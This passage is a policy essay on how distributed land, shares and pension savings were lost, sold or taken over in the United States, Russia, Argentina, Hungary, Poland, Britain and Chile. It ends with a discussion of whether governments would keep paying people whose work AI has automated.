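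For people who received their first assets from the state, legal protection would depend on the terms. *Tyler* protects traditional kinds of property, and a newly created claim, such as a personal account in a national AI fund, is not one. If the statute creating the account let Congress change its terms, courts would probably treat it like Social Security, whatever it was called. Ordinary company shares would give new owners the same protection as other shareholders and the right to sell immediately.

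## Land and shares given to many people: losses by sale, debt and guardianship

The right to sell adds to the value of shares, but selling is also a common way to lose them. Governments have several times given land or shares to many people with little money, under different rules on sale. Russians could sell their privatisation vouchers at once. Native American families who received plots of reservation land usually had to wait 25 years before selling, unless officials ended the wait early. The Osage of Oklahoma received an oil income that passed mainly by inheritance, and Alaska Natives received company shares that they still cannot sell.

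### Reservation land under the Dawes Act

Tribes held most reservation land in common until Congress passed the General Allotment Act, or Dawes Act, in 1887. It authorised the president to divide reservations into plots, usually of 40 to 160 acres. Some supporters believed private property would turn Native Americans into settled farmers. Others wanted the land for settlers, railways and mines, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*.

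The government held each plot in trust for 25 years. The family could farm it but could not sell or mortgage it, and the county could not tax it. When the trust ended, the family received a fee patent, a document granting full ownership. The family could then sell the land but had to pay property tax on it.

After officials had marked out the plots, the government could buy the remaining "surplus" land from the tribe and sell it to settlers. On a reservation of 500,000 acres with 1,000 residents, plots averaging 100 acres would leave a surplus of 400,000 acres. The government held the proceeds for the tribe, but Congress could spend them on the tribe's "education and civilization". Under the Act, officials were to negotiate these purchases. But in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court let Congress dispose of a reservation's surplus land although a treaty required the consent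 of three quarters of the adult men.

Native Americans held 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the allotment policy, a loss of 90 million acres. The National Library of Medicine's *1887* gives a slightly lower loss of more than 86 million acres. About 60 million acres of the lost land was surplus land, which no individual had owned or chosen to sell, so the total is poor evidence that people squander property they are given.

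Owners lost another 27 million acres after Congress loosened the restrictions on individual plots. A 1902 law let heirs sell land they had inherited, even while it was in trust. The Burke Act of 1906 let the Secretary of the Interior declare an owner "competent" and end the trust early, without the owner's consent or even knowledge. The land then became taxable, and some families lost it at tax auctions while they believed it was still in trust. For others, the 25-year trust only delayed a sale, because they still had no other means of support when it ended. The Dawes Act had given them no farm equipment or training, and much of the land was unsuitable for crops.

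### Osage oil income and the guardians

The Dawes Act did not apply to the Osage, who had bought their own reservation, and this helped their leaders negotiate better terms, according to the Osage Nation. Under a law passed for them (U.S. Congress, 1906), members divided the surface land, but the tribe kept the oil, gas and other minerals in common. The government collected the royalties and paid them out every quarter in equal shares, which became known as headrights, one for each of the 2,229 people on the tribal roll. Osages born after June 1907 could get a headright only from an existing holder, usually by inheritance.

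Osage families later lost most of the surface land, but the mineral estate, which covers about 1.47 million acres, is still whole. The same people had both assets at the same time, so the contrast is good evidence that holding an asset in common helps preserve it, though it doesn't show that the income reached the right people.

Osages who wanted to control their own money and sell land generally needed a certificate of competency from the Secretary of the Interior. In 1912 Congress also gave Oklahoma's county courts authority over the property of Osages they found incompetent (Rarick 1978, *Lands Allotted Among the Osage Indians*). The courts appointed guardians, often local white lawyers and businessmen, supposedly to protect the Osage from swindlers and from their own spending.

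In 1921 the U.S. Congress limited adults without a certificate to $1,000 a quarter and had the government invest the rest. But if an adult had a guardian, the guardian received the whole income. The U.S. Supreme Court then held that the Secretary could not dictate how guardians invested it. By 1925 a headright paid about $3,350 a quarter, so a guardian who passed on $1,000 would have kept control of $2,350. One guardian bought a car for $250 and sold it to his ward for $1,250.

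Marriage gave outsiders another way to get the money, because a white husband could inherit his Osage wife's headright. William Hale, a cattleman, had a nephew, Ernest Burkhart, who was married to an Osage woman named Mollie. Between 1921 and 1923, someone shot one of her sisters, her mother died of suspected poisoning, and a bomb killed another sister and that sister's husband. Mollie inherited much of the family's wealth, which would have gone to Burkhart if she had died too. Courts convicted Hale, Burkhart and three other men between 1926 and 1929, according to Digital Prairie's *Reign of Terror*. At least 60 Osages were murdered or disappeared between 1921 and 1925, according to National Geographic's *Murder. Greed. Conspiracy. What really happened in Osage County?*

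In February 1925 the U.S. Congress (1925) barred anyone convicted of killing an Osage from inheriting the victim's estate. It also allowed only heirs "of Indian blood" to inherit from Osages of at least half Indian ancestry, but exempted people who were already married to them, such as Burkhart. New guardians generally needed the Secretary's approval, and could receive only $1,000 a quarter for an adult. Both the county court and a federal official had to approve their spending.

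The reform shifted power from the guardians to the Interior Department, which then failed the Osage in other ways. The Osage sued in 1999 and 2000 over the government's management of the tribe's money and minerals, and won judgments of about $331 million for claims from 1972 to 2000. In 2011 the government agreed to pay $380 million to end the litigation, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *United States and Osage Tribe Announce $380 Million Settlement* (2011). That came to $155,136 for each headright, according to the editorial *Settlement finally brings some justice to Osage Nation* (2011).

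Non-Osages still receive part of the oil income because they hold about 26% of headrights. A 1984 law makes it hard even for willing holders to return them, because they must offer them for sale to several classes of Osage buyers in a fixed order. The Osage Minerals Council (2021) said nobody had used this procedure in over two decades. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Non-Osage Headright Holders* (2022) lists the University of Texas as holding 2.75 headrights. At the September 2026 payment of $6,230 per headright, the university would receive about $17,100 for the quarter.

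### Russia's vouchers

In October 1992 Russia began giving each citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. The vouchers had a face value of 10,000 roubles, or about $40, and the government set aside 35% of the companies' shares for them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Quiet Start for Russia's Privatization*. The government offered 148 million vouchers, according to The Moscow Times' *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization*.

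Holders could buy shares in their own employer, bid for another company at auction, put the voucher into an investment fund, or sell it. At auction, the number of shares a voucher bought depended on how many vouchers people bid for the company, not on the voucher's face value. If holders bid 10,000 vouchers for 200,000 shares, each voucher bought 20 shares, but if they bid 50,000, each bought four.

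A seller's return depended heavily on timing. A voucher fetched nearly 50,000 roubles (roughly $28) on 25 March 1994 but only 20,000 (roughly $10) by 1 June, according to The Moscow Times' *The Voucher a Compromise That Worked*. A week later, the price rose by almost 16,000 roubles in a day after Moscow's mayor dropped his opposition to the scheme.

About 30% of Russians sold their vouchers for cash and 46% invested them, according to The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out on Voucher Privatization*. Gateway to Russia's *How privatization changed the Soviet economy 30 years ago* reports instead that half of holders invested in their own workplace, while a quarter of vouchers went to funds and a quarter were sold. It also reports that only 136 of 646 funds ever paid a dividend. People who sold their vouchers for a few dollars may therefore have done better than those who invested in a fund.

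The programme succeeded in creating many owners. Lieberman and Nellis (1995) report in *Russia* that by mid-1994, 40 million Russians held shares in companies or funds, and 12,000 to 14,000 medium and large companies had become private. But control went mainly to insiders. The reformers had let workers and managers buy shares cheaply because these groups could otherwise have blocked privatisation. Under the most popular option, employees could buy 51% of their company's voting shares. Managers then pressed workers to vote as management wished, or bought the shares of workers, many of whom were short of money because the company had not paid their wages.

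The investment funds were too small to act as a counterweight. According to Galbithink's *Voucher Privatization Funds*, they collected 23.2% of all vouchers, but their ownership share was only about a quarter of that, which works out at roughly 6% of the privatised companies.

Several of the largest fortunes among Russia's oligarchs, the small group of businessmen who ended up owning much of the country's industry, came from a 1995 scheme that was separate from the vouchers. Banks lent the government money against its remaining stakes in oil and metal companies. When the government did not repay, the banks auctioned the stakes, often to their own affiliates. One bank secured 38% of Norilsk Nickel, a giant mining company, with a loan of $170 million. Many Russians blame the vouchers for the oligarchs' rise, but voucher holders had never owned these shares, so a ban on selling vouchers would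 not have stopped the oligarchs from getting them.

### Alaska Native corporations

In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by transferring about 44 million acres and $962.5 million to new corporations owned by Native shareholders. Most received 100 shares in one of twelve regional corporations, and many also received shares in a village corporation. For twenty years they could not sell or pledge these shares, and creditors could not seize them.

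As the ban's expiry in December 1991 approached, many shareholders feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and their land. They also worried that property taxes would force the corporations to sell land, as had happened to many families under the Dawes Act. Under amendments signed in February 1988, the ban stays in place unless a majority of a corporation's voting shares is cast to lift it. No regional corporation has done so. The amendments also protected undeveloped land from property tax and most creditors.

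The change of default matters because many shareholders do not vote. Under the rules before 1988, the shares would have become saleable if nobody acted, but now the ban on selling them stays in place unless someone acts. Alaska's public dividend works the opposite way, because inaction reduces the payment.

The ban preserved ownership but did not ensure good management. The economist Steve Colt estimated that, between 1973 and 1993, the regional corporations lost about 80% of their original cash endowment in business operations. One of them, Bering Straits, filed for bankruptcy in 1986. Several others raised cash by selling their tax losses to profitable companies, which Congress allowed for a few years. Shareholders who expected losses could vote against the directors but could not sell their shares.

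Dividends since then have varied widely. In 2000, after selling telecommunications investments, Cook Inlet Region paid about $50,000 to each holder of 100 shares. Other corporations have paid little or nothing for years at a time. To reduce these differences, the 1971 law requires each regional corporation to divide 70% of its net revenue from timber and minerals among all twelve. A shareholder in a region without oil or metals therefore gets some income from regions that have them. This gives shareholders part of the diversification they would otherwise have to get by selling some of their shares and buying others.

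The original settlement gave no shares to anyone born after 18 December 1971. They could inherit shares, but five children dividing their family's 200 shares would get only 40 each. Since 1988 shareholders have been able to vote to issue shares to younger Natives, and about half of the regional corporations have done so. This reduces existing holders' dividends. If 10,000 people share a $10 million dividend equally, each gets $1,000, but if another 5,000 join them, each gets $667.

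### What a ban on sale costs

When Congress ended allotment in 1934, it froze the plots still in trust, and many remain in trust today. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (*Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, 2020) used satellite images to compare these plots with fee-simple plots, which owners can sell freely, in the same small neighbourhoods. To check that officials had not favoured better land when releasing plots, they used the fact that younger children received their plots later, so those plots were less likely to leave trust before 1934. Owners used fee-simple land about half a standard deviation more intensively than trust land. The economists roughly estimate that full title adds $973 to $4,765 to the value of an acre, or $156,000 to $762,000 for a 160-acre plot.

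Banks will not lend against land they cannot seize, so owners struggle to finance a building or an irrigation system. Inheritance also causes problems because it divides ownership without dividing the land. If a plot starts with one owner and each owner leaves their share to four children, it has 64 owners after three generations, and a rent of $1,600 a year pays each of them $25. *The Costs of 'Tenancy in Common'* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2019) reports that the heirs must agree almost unanimously before they can sell the land or change its use.

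These costs are serious, but the estimate measures land value and doesn't show how the families who first received the land fared. Much of the fee-simple land passed to other people, who collected the gains. The 2020 study also found that since 1974, development on tribally owned land and on fee-simple land has pulled ahead of development on trust plots equally fast. A tribe can plan for a large area without needing the consent of many co-owners. Common ownership may therefore avoid much of the loss in value from a ban on sales, while still preventing individuals from selling.

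There are good reasons to let people sell. A parent with a sick child may need $5,000 now more than $200 a year for life. An employee who owns shares in their company can lose their job and savings in the same month. Freely traded shares also let a buyer take over a badly run company, a threat that directors of Alaska's Native corporations do not face. Supporters of Russia's vouchers expected trading to bring in investors with money and expertise. In *Voucher privatization*, Boycko et al. argued that programmes designed to win political support could also be economically efficient, though Boycko helped run the Russian programme.

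These arguments work best when owners know what the asset is worth and are not desperate. Many Russians met neither condition in 1993, when prices rose about ninefold in a year and there was little record of what private companies could earn. If many poor households receive the same asset and need cash at the same time, their sales also lower the price each of them gets. A sale also leaves the seller's children without the asset, and they may have no wages with which to buy it back.

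A temporary ban on sales would give owners time to learn the asset's value, but the Dawes Act shows that extra time helps little if the owners remain poor. It may be better to let holders sell their shares back to the corporation but not to outsiders. In 1995 Congress allowed Cook Inlet Region to buy back shares, so that shareholders who wanted cash could get it while the land stayed under Native control. A corporation needs money to do this, however, and has an incentive to underpay, so sellers would need an independent valuation.

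Someone also has to decide on exceptions to a ban, and that power is valuable. Officials used it to release land from trust against the owners' wishes, and guardians enriched themselves through their control over people whom courts had declared incompetent. A uniform rule, such as Alaska's, gives officials less opportunity to do this because nobody has to judge whether each shareholder is fit to own property.

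A ban on sale also lasts only as long as the statute keeps it in force. About 80% of land within the jurisdiction of Oklahoma's Five Tribes had restricted status in 1916, and less than 2% has it now, according to KGOU, a public radio station. A 1947 law removed the restrictions when land passed to heirs with less than half Native ancestry, so land lost its protection as families intermarried.

### Owning the income and controlling the company

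A household can keep its shares and still lose the income from them if somebody else controls the company. In 1999 the Russian oil company Yukos held majority stakes in several producers that also had small shareholders. According to the legal scholars Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova, Yukos had the producers agree to sell their oil for about $1.30 a barrel, around a tenth of the world price. The buyers resold the oil and kept the difference. The small shareholders kept their shares but had little prospect of a dividend.

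Osages with headrights have even less control. According to the Osage Nation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a headright is a right to quarterly payments, not a share of the minerals, and a federal agency runs the mineral estate from day to day. Holders elect a council that deals with leases, but they cannot individually decide where companies drill or whom the agency hires.

Their income is nonetheless harder to divert than a dividend, because a royalty is a share of what the oil sells for, before the company deducts its costs. Suppose a company sells $10 million of oil and spends $6 million producing it. A 20% royalty pays $2 million, while a fifth of the profit would be $800,000. If the managers pay themselves an extra $4 million, the profit disappears but the royalty is still $2 million. The managers could still cheat by reporting a low price for the oil, as Yukos's producers did, so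 somebody has to check the price. The US government was supposed to do this for the Osage, and one of the claims the Osage won in court was that it had failed to collect royalties on the right price.

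## Personal savings accounts that states closed, froze or took over

Governments have often tried to make pensions safer by turning them into savings. Workers pay part of their wages into accounts in their own names, and private companies invest the money. Because the accounts already hold assets, workers need not rely on a future parliament to pay them. Thirty countries replaced all or part of their state pensions with such accounts between 1981 and 2014, but eighteen had reversed course by 2018, according to the International Labour Organization's *Reversing pension privatization*. Some governments only redirected new contributions to the state scheme, as Russia has done since 2014, and left existing savings in the accounts. Argentina, Hungary and Poland also took savings that workers had already built up.

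### Argentina: one law for every account

Argentina introduced personal savings accounts in 1994. By September 2008 the funds held the equivalent of $30 billion, or 9.4% of national income, with 60% of it in federal government securities, according to a US embassy cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate*. A year earlier the government had invited members to return to the state pension, and the vast majority had declined.

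In October 2008 President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner proposed to abolish the accounts. The Senate approved the proposal by 46 votes to 18 on 20 November, according to another cable, WikiLeaks' *cable 08BUENOSAIRES1680* (2008). The law moved all the assets, and members' contributions of 11% of salary, to the state pension agency. The assets were then worth $23 billion and the contributions $4.5 billion a year, according to the Associated Press' *Argentina Makes Pension Fund Takeover Official* (2008).

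The government said it was protecting pensioners from the financial crisis. The economic analyst Rogelio Frigerio called the takeover "a desperate measure to fill the coffers of the public sector", according to MercoPress (2008). Both descriptions were partly true. The funds' government bonds had lost up to 40% of their value in a year, partly because investors doubted that Argentina would repay them, so the government was protecting savers from losses that its own poor credit had helped cause. In a Latinobarómetro poll in late 2008, about 90% of Argentines supported government control of pensions.

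In exchange, the state guaranteed pensions "equal or greater" than those under the private system. A 35-year-old worker, unlike someone already drawing a pension, could not check this, because the private account had no set pension amount. Argentina has since changed the formula for raising pensions several times, and inflation has eroded their value.

In 2014, Argentina's Supreme Court rejected a member's challenge to the takeover, but in 2016 it ordered the state to return another member's voluntary contributions. The takeover also exposed the savings to the state's creditors. A judge in New York froze fund assets held there after investors with unpaid Argentine bonds argued that the money now belonged to the government. An appeals court lifted the freeze in 2009.

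### Hungary: pressure to switch

Hungary let members keep their private pension accounts but made keeping them costly. Since 1998 new workers had paid part of their wages into a private fund, which was supposed to provide a quarter of their pension, with the state providing the rest. By 2010 the funds had about three million members. That December parliament gave them until 31 January 2011 to declare that they were staying, and treated silence as a decision to leave. Those who stayed would earn no further state pension, although their employers would still pay 24% of their salaries into the state scheme.

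Only 102,000 members, about 3%, stayed in Hungary's private pension funds, according to Professional Pensions. IPE's *Pension funds transfer €12bn to Hungarian government* (2011) reports that the funds handed over 2.9 trillion forints (€11.8 billion). People who left became entitled to a full state pension and could keep their investment gains, but the state took the capital.

Hungary's government wanted to keep its 2011 deficit within the 3% of national income it had agreed with the International Monetary Fund, according to OSW's *Hungary*. By its own account, the government spent 434 billion forints of the savings it had taken over on that year's pension deficit. It used much of the rest to reduce public debt, but by 2013 the debt was back at its 2010 level of about 82% of national income, partly because the forint had fallen.

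Savers had little help from the courts. Parliament had removed much of the Constitutional Court's power over public finance four weeks before it passed the pension law. In *E.B. v. Hungary* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint from a lawyer who had kept her account. By then parliament had restored the right of people like her to a state pension, multiplied by

h + 0.75 × (1 − h),

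where h is the share of her working life after September 2010. For someone with 10 of 40 working years before that date, h is 0.75 and the multiplier is about 0.94. A state pension of 200,000 forints a month would become 187,500, and the private account would have to supply the difference. The court found no interference with E.B.'s possessions, because her old savings were still in her account and her later contributions had earned her a state pension. It added that she had chosen her own position.

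The court was therefore judging a milder law than the one that had made almost everyone else leave. E.B. still had her savings, so the court did not have to decide whether the state could lawfully press three million people to give up theirs.

Keeping the account did not guarantee an income from it either. Iván Gara had 5.3 million forints (about €17,800) in his private fund when he reached retirement age in September 2013. He complained that part of his pension went unpaid because no law provided for it, according to the summary of *Gara v. Hungary* (2018).

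Savers did not necessarily lose from the exchange. *Reversing Privatization and Re-Nationalizing Pensions in Hungary*, an International Labour Organization study, found that high administrative costs had kept the private funds' returns below even conservative expectations. It concluded that the change made pensions more adequate, but criticised the undemocratic process and the use of pension reserves for other purposes.

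### Poland: cancelling the state's own bonds

On 3 February 2014 Poland's private pension funds transferred securities with a face value of 153.2 billion złoty, then about $49 billion, to the state pension institution. Treasury securities made up 130.2 billion złoty of this, according to the Polish Ministry of Finance's *Information on the transfer of part of open pension funds’ assets*. The law required each fund to transfer 51.5% of its assets and gave members matching rights in the state scheme, as EBRD's *Poland's new pension measures* explains. A worker with 100,000 złoty in a fund would have kept 48,500 there, and the state would have recorded the other 51,500 in the worker's name, to be paid out as a pension.

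The finance ministry then cancelled the bonds. Public debt fell by 145 billion złoty, or 8.5% of national income, according to Jakubowski's *Open pension funds market after the reform of 2014*. But the government still owed the money, now to future pensioners instead of the funds. The official figures didn't show this because they count bonds as public debt but leave out most pension promises. Unlike a bond, which has a fixed repayment date and amount, a pension depends on a formula that parliament can change.

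In November 2015 the Constitutional Tribunal found the law "largely legal", as IPE's headline put it. It reasoned that the compulsory contributions in the funds were public money, so the state had only moved its own money from one part of the pension system to another. Having accounts in their own names did not make members owners in the constitutional sense. The companies that managed the funds may have been better protected than the savers, since foreign investors could seek damages under international law, as the law firm Gessel pointed out.

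### Britain: deposits that ended and accounts that stayed

Britain's Child Trust Fund gave an account to children born between September 2002 and 2 January 2011. The government paid in £250, or £500 for poorer families, soon after birth and promised a similar payment at age seven. The child owned the money but could not withdraw it before 18.

In 2010 a new government needed to reduce a large deficit. It stopped the payments at age seven that August and closed the scheme to babies born after 2 January 2011. Together these changes saved around £500 million a year. The government did not touch the money already in the accounts, so a child who turned seven in September 2010 kept the first payment but did not get the second.

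In 2024 the tax authority said that more than 670,000 young adults had not claimed their accounts, which held an average of about £2,200. Some did not know they had an account, because officials had opened it when their parents did not.

### Chile: withdrawals by the holders

Chileans withdrew about $50 billion from their own pension accounts during the pandemic, roughly a quarter of what the funds had held. Congress let them take out 10% of their savings in July 2020, and again in December 2020 and April 2021. President Sebastián Piñera opposed the withdrawals, but the Constitutional Court refused to hear his challenge to the third. Congress rejected further rounds from late 2021.

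Each round also had a minimum of about 1 million pesos (then about $1,300), so small savers could take far more than 10% of their balance. Ignoring investment returns, someone with 5 million pesos who took the minimum three times had 2 million left, a loss of 60%, while someone with 30 million who took 10% each time lost 27%. Millions of accounts ended up empty.

Many people had good reason to withdraw their savings, because they had lost their jobs and needed the money. But compulsory savings schemes exist to stop people from spending their pensions early, and here voters persuaded legislators to lift that restriction. Courts could not protect the savings because the owners themselves wanted to spend them.

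### Trump Accounts

In July 2025 Congress created Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for American children. The Treasury deposits $1,000 for each US citizen born from 2025 to 2028 if an adult applies. According to the IRS's *Notice of intent to issue regulations* (2025), the child owns the account. Until the year the child turns 18, the money must stay in low-cost funds that track an index of mainly American companies, and nobody can normally withdraw it. Relatives, employers and others may together add up to $5,000 a year.

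From the start of that year, the rules for ordinary retirement accounts apply. ABC News' *Trump announces 'historic' enrollment of 70 million children into Trump Accounts* (2026) reports that owners may spend the money only on approved purposes, such as tuition or a house. But the IRS rules let them withdraw it for any purpose, though they generally owe an extra 10% tax before age 59½ unless an exception applies.

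Trump Accounts opened for contributions on 4 July 2026, and on 1 October the Treasury automatically enrolled 60 million children whose parents had not signed up. By December there were nearly 70 million accounts. Only about 1.7 million children, a quarter of those eligible, had received the $1,000, because it requires a separate application that automatic enrolment does not include (EconoTimes, *Trump Accounts*, 2026). Fewer than 1% of the automatic accounts were claimed in the first week (Paudel, *60 million children got Trump Accounts*, 2026).

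About 27 million Trump Accounts held just over $9 billion in total. Federal deposits can make up only $1.7 billion of this. *Trump Accounts hit major milestone as family contributions surpass $1 billion* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that families and friends had added more than $1 billion. Most of the rest probably came from a $6.25 billion gift by Michael and Susan Dell.

The $1,000 deposit is far too small to live on. At a 5% annual return after inflation, it grows to about $2,400 in 18 years, which would pay $96 a year at a 4% payout. If relatives also added $5,000 every year, the account would reach about $143,000 and could pay $5,700 a year.

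### What a later Congress could end, tax or take

The $1,000 deposits will end unless Congress extends them, because the law covers only children born through 2028. If Congress repealed them earlier, the roughly 5 million eligible children who had not yet received the money would probably have no claim to it, because under *Atkins* people own a benefit only as the current law defines it.

Owners will pay income tax when they withdraw the federal deposit and any investment gains. Congress could later raise that tax on money already in the accounts, remove the exceptions for tuition and first homes, or count the balance when deciding who qualifies for other benefits. An annual tax on gains that owners had not yet withdrawn would raise the question that *Moore* left open.

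To move the investments themselves into Social Security, as Argentina did, Congress would have to take them. That would resemble the raisin reserve in *Horne*, and the government would owe compensation. Congress could offer a larger future pension instead of cash, but owners could object that under *Flemming* a later Congress might cancel it. Owners would also have a better answer than Polish savers had to the claim that the accounts held public money, because contributions are voluntary and much of the money is a private gift.

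Hungary's method would be harder to challenge. Under a similar law, Congress would let owners keep their accounts but deny future Social Security benefits to those who did. Congress may change those benefits, and owners who gave up their accounts would have signed a form agreeing to it. Those owners could argue that the government may not make people surrender property to obtain a benefit, but the outcome is uncertain.

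### Delivered assets and promised payments

Britain's experience supports a distinction between assets already in the owner's account and payments the state has promised but not yet made. The government could cancel promised payments without taking anything from anyone. In *Bábik and Others v. Hungary* (2013), European judges similarly rejected a complaint from police and other law-enforcement officers whose early pensions parliament had abolished. The judges considered the complaint premature because the officers had not yet retired.

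The three takeovers show that putting assets in personal accounts is not enough to protect them. Government bonds made up 60% of the Argentine funds, and Treasury securities made up 85% of what Poland took, so savers already depended on the state to pay. Poland did not take the funds' company shares, though a government that needs cash can sell shares too.

The savings were also compulsory and locked until retirement. Polish judges treated compulsory contributions as public money, and Argentine judges ordered the return of voluntary contributions only. Because of the lock, members who saw a takeover coming could not move their savings out of the state's reach. Early access carries the opposite risk, as in Chile, because members may spend their savings. If the lock ends at 18, as in a Trump Account, the state could take the money before then and the owner could spend it afterwards.

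Size probably mattered too. Britain's accounts held a few billion pounds when the annual deficit was around £150 billion, so taking them would have caused outrage for little gain. The Argentine and Hungarian funds were each worth about a tenth of national income. Trump Accounts are currently closer to the British case. But if 70 million accounts each held the $250,000 needed to pay $10,000 a year, they would total $17.5 trillion, more than half of America's annual national income. That would give a government short of money much more reason to attempt a takeover, and the owners much more reason to resist one than Hungarians had.

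## Whether governments keep paying people whose work they no longer need

People who stand to lose an income can vote against the government, strike, refuse to pay tax or riot. Some writers on AI argue that people's power to do this depends on their being useful, and that governments would stop paying them once machines could do their work. If so, whether a household held a benefit, a dividend or an account would matter less, because none of them would last long once the household's work was no longer needed.

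### The argument from lost leverage

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Elites accepted welfare states because they needed ordinary people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers.
2. Advanced automation would remove that need.
3. A promise that rests on need lapses when the need goes.
4. Benefits will therefore not last once machines do nearly all the work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the broadest version of this argument. People influence governments by voting, and also indirectly, because governments depend on them to pay tax, staff offices and serve in the army. The paper suggests that the indirect influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because it has always been there. If AI systems produced the revenue and did the policing, elections could continue while governments had less and less reason to act on the results. Nobody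 would have to plan this, since each government and company would replace people to keep up with its rivals.

A narrower version is called the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" said to afflict countries rich in oil or minerals. A government that depends on oil revenue gains little by educating its people or keeping them healthy. One that depended on taxes from a few AI companies would be in the same position. It might also fear falling behind rival states if it taxed those companies to support the population.

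In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) applies the argument to universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. Elites who needed neither workers nor soldiers would have no material reason to fund UBI, and could more easily avoid the taxes that paid for it. A family that owns a car factory now pays tax on its profits, its payroll and much of what it buys. If it converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, there would be no sales or wages to tax. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

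### Did welfare states grow out of need?

Much of the argument draws on a theory about the right to vote. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer men, who would predictably tax them, because they feared revolution and could not always prevent it with money. The danger came and went, for example with recessions, so elites could promise benefits while crowds were in the streets, but everyone knew they would have a reason to stop paying once the crowds went home. The vote made the promise credible because poorer voters could then set the taxes themselves.

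Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a revolution would be worth $600 a year to each poor household, and that the elite can pay each household at most $1,000 in a year when revolution threatens. If revolution threatens nine years in ten, households can expect about $900 a year on average, so they take the money. If it threatens one year in ten, they can expect only about $100 a year, so they will revolt while they can unless they get the vote, which would bring them $1,000 every year.

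A constant threat can therefore produce benefits without democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced social insurance in the 1880s but was still governed by an elite until 1918.

British history fits the theory fairly well. Parliament widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, each time after unrest. Earl Grey, the prime minister in 1831, said that year that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, though the First World War accounts for part of that. The Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901, partly because more workers had skills.

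The pattern extends beyond Britain. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* recounts how the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany were followed by reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) tested the theory on European countries from 1820 to 1938. They used revolutions abroad as a proxy for fear of revolution, which can't be observed directly, because such events could inspire rebels and alarm rulers at home. Each additional revolutionary event was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75% higher odds of a suffrage reform.

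Countries that were about to reform anyway may have been more exposed to unrest from abroad. But Aidt and Jensen calculate that such hidden differences would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the factors they controlled for to explain the whole result.

Historians have other explanations, including changing values, parties competing for new voters, and pressure from the middle class. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that these contributed, especially to votes for women. University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* adds that states could not tax and redistribute much before they widened the vote. If so, elites did not really have the option of buying people off, as they do in the model.

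This evidence is mainly about fear, whereas the argument about automation is mainly about need, and one can exist without the other. Slaveholders in the American South needed their workers but paid them nothing. Southern states later took the vote from most Black men while landowners still relied on their labour. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Being useful gives people power only if they can refuse to work, and employers with enough force can prevent them from refusing.

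The state's need for soldiers and workers explains some benefits better than others. Britain began to provide school meals in 1906, after the army had rejected many volunteers for the Boer War as unfit. Two years later it introduced pensions for poor people over 70, whom neither the army nor the factories wanted. Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that war led to wider suffrage. The premise that elites paid because they needed people is therefore partly true, but there is at least as much evidence that they paid because they feared revolt or competed for votes.

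### Would automation take away people's power?

Automating factories and offices would end the threat of a strike, but governments would also have to automate the police and the army to end the threat of a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot treat the population too badly while its soldiers come from that population, because those soldiers may refuse orders or let others overthrow it. Machines would carry out the orders unless someone had designed them to refuse.

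Surveillance can weaken protest well before robots replace soldiers. Carvalho cites research on China which found that local governments responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduced it.

Automation could also make revolt more rewarding. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rebels take over the country's capital stock, but the fighting destroys some of it. Factories that ran themselves would be worth more to rebels than ones that needed managers and engineers who might flee. But rebels would also need control of the software, and the owners could presumably lock them out.

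Whether governments keep paying also depends on the order of events. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technology will advance without interruption while people lose power. Large job losses would probably come while AI companies still needed builders, electricians and public tolerance. People would then have a grievance and some leverage, which they could use to demand lasting guarantees or to slow the technology down.

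### The comparison with oil states

Oil states are the closest existing case of governments that do not need their people's taxes. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar association, but exports of farm products and other commodities did not. Ross proposed that oil lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for larger security forces.

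Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged such findings in 2011. A country may be both undemocratic and dependent on oil because of a third factor, such as a history that left it with little other industry. They therefore followed each country over time, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no sign that countries became less democratic as their resource income grew. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they classed 45 as politically unharmed or better off, and only eight as possibly harmed.

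Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. Most of those two centuries provide little evidence about oil. As late as 1949, only four countries produced at least $100 of oil per person a year (in 2007 dollars), compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until producing countries nationalised the industry in the 1970s.

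From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500 of oil per person. Andersen and Ross also objected that Haber and Menaldo had judged the 53 countries without comparing them with countries that lacked resources. Many of the 53 had become more democratic, but more slowly than the rest of the world.

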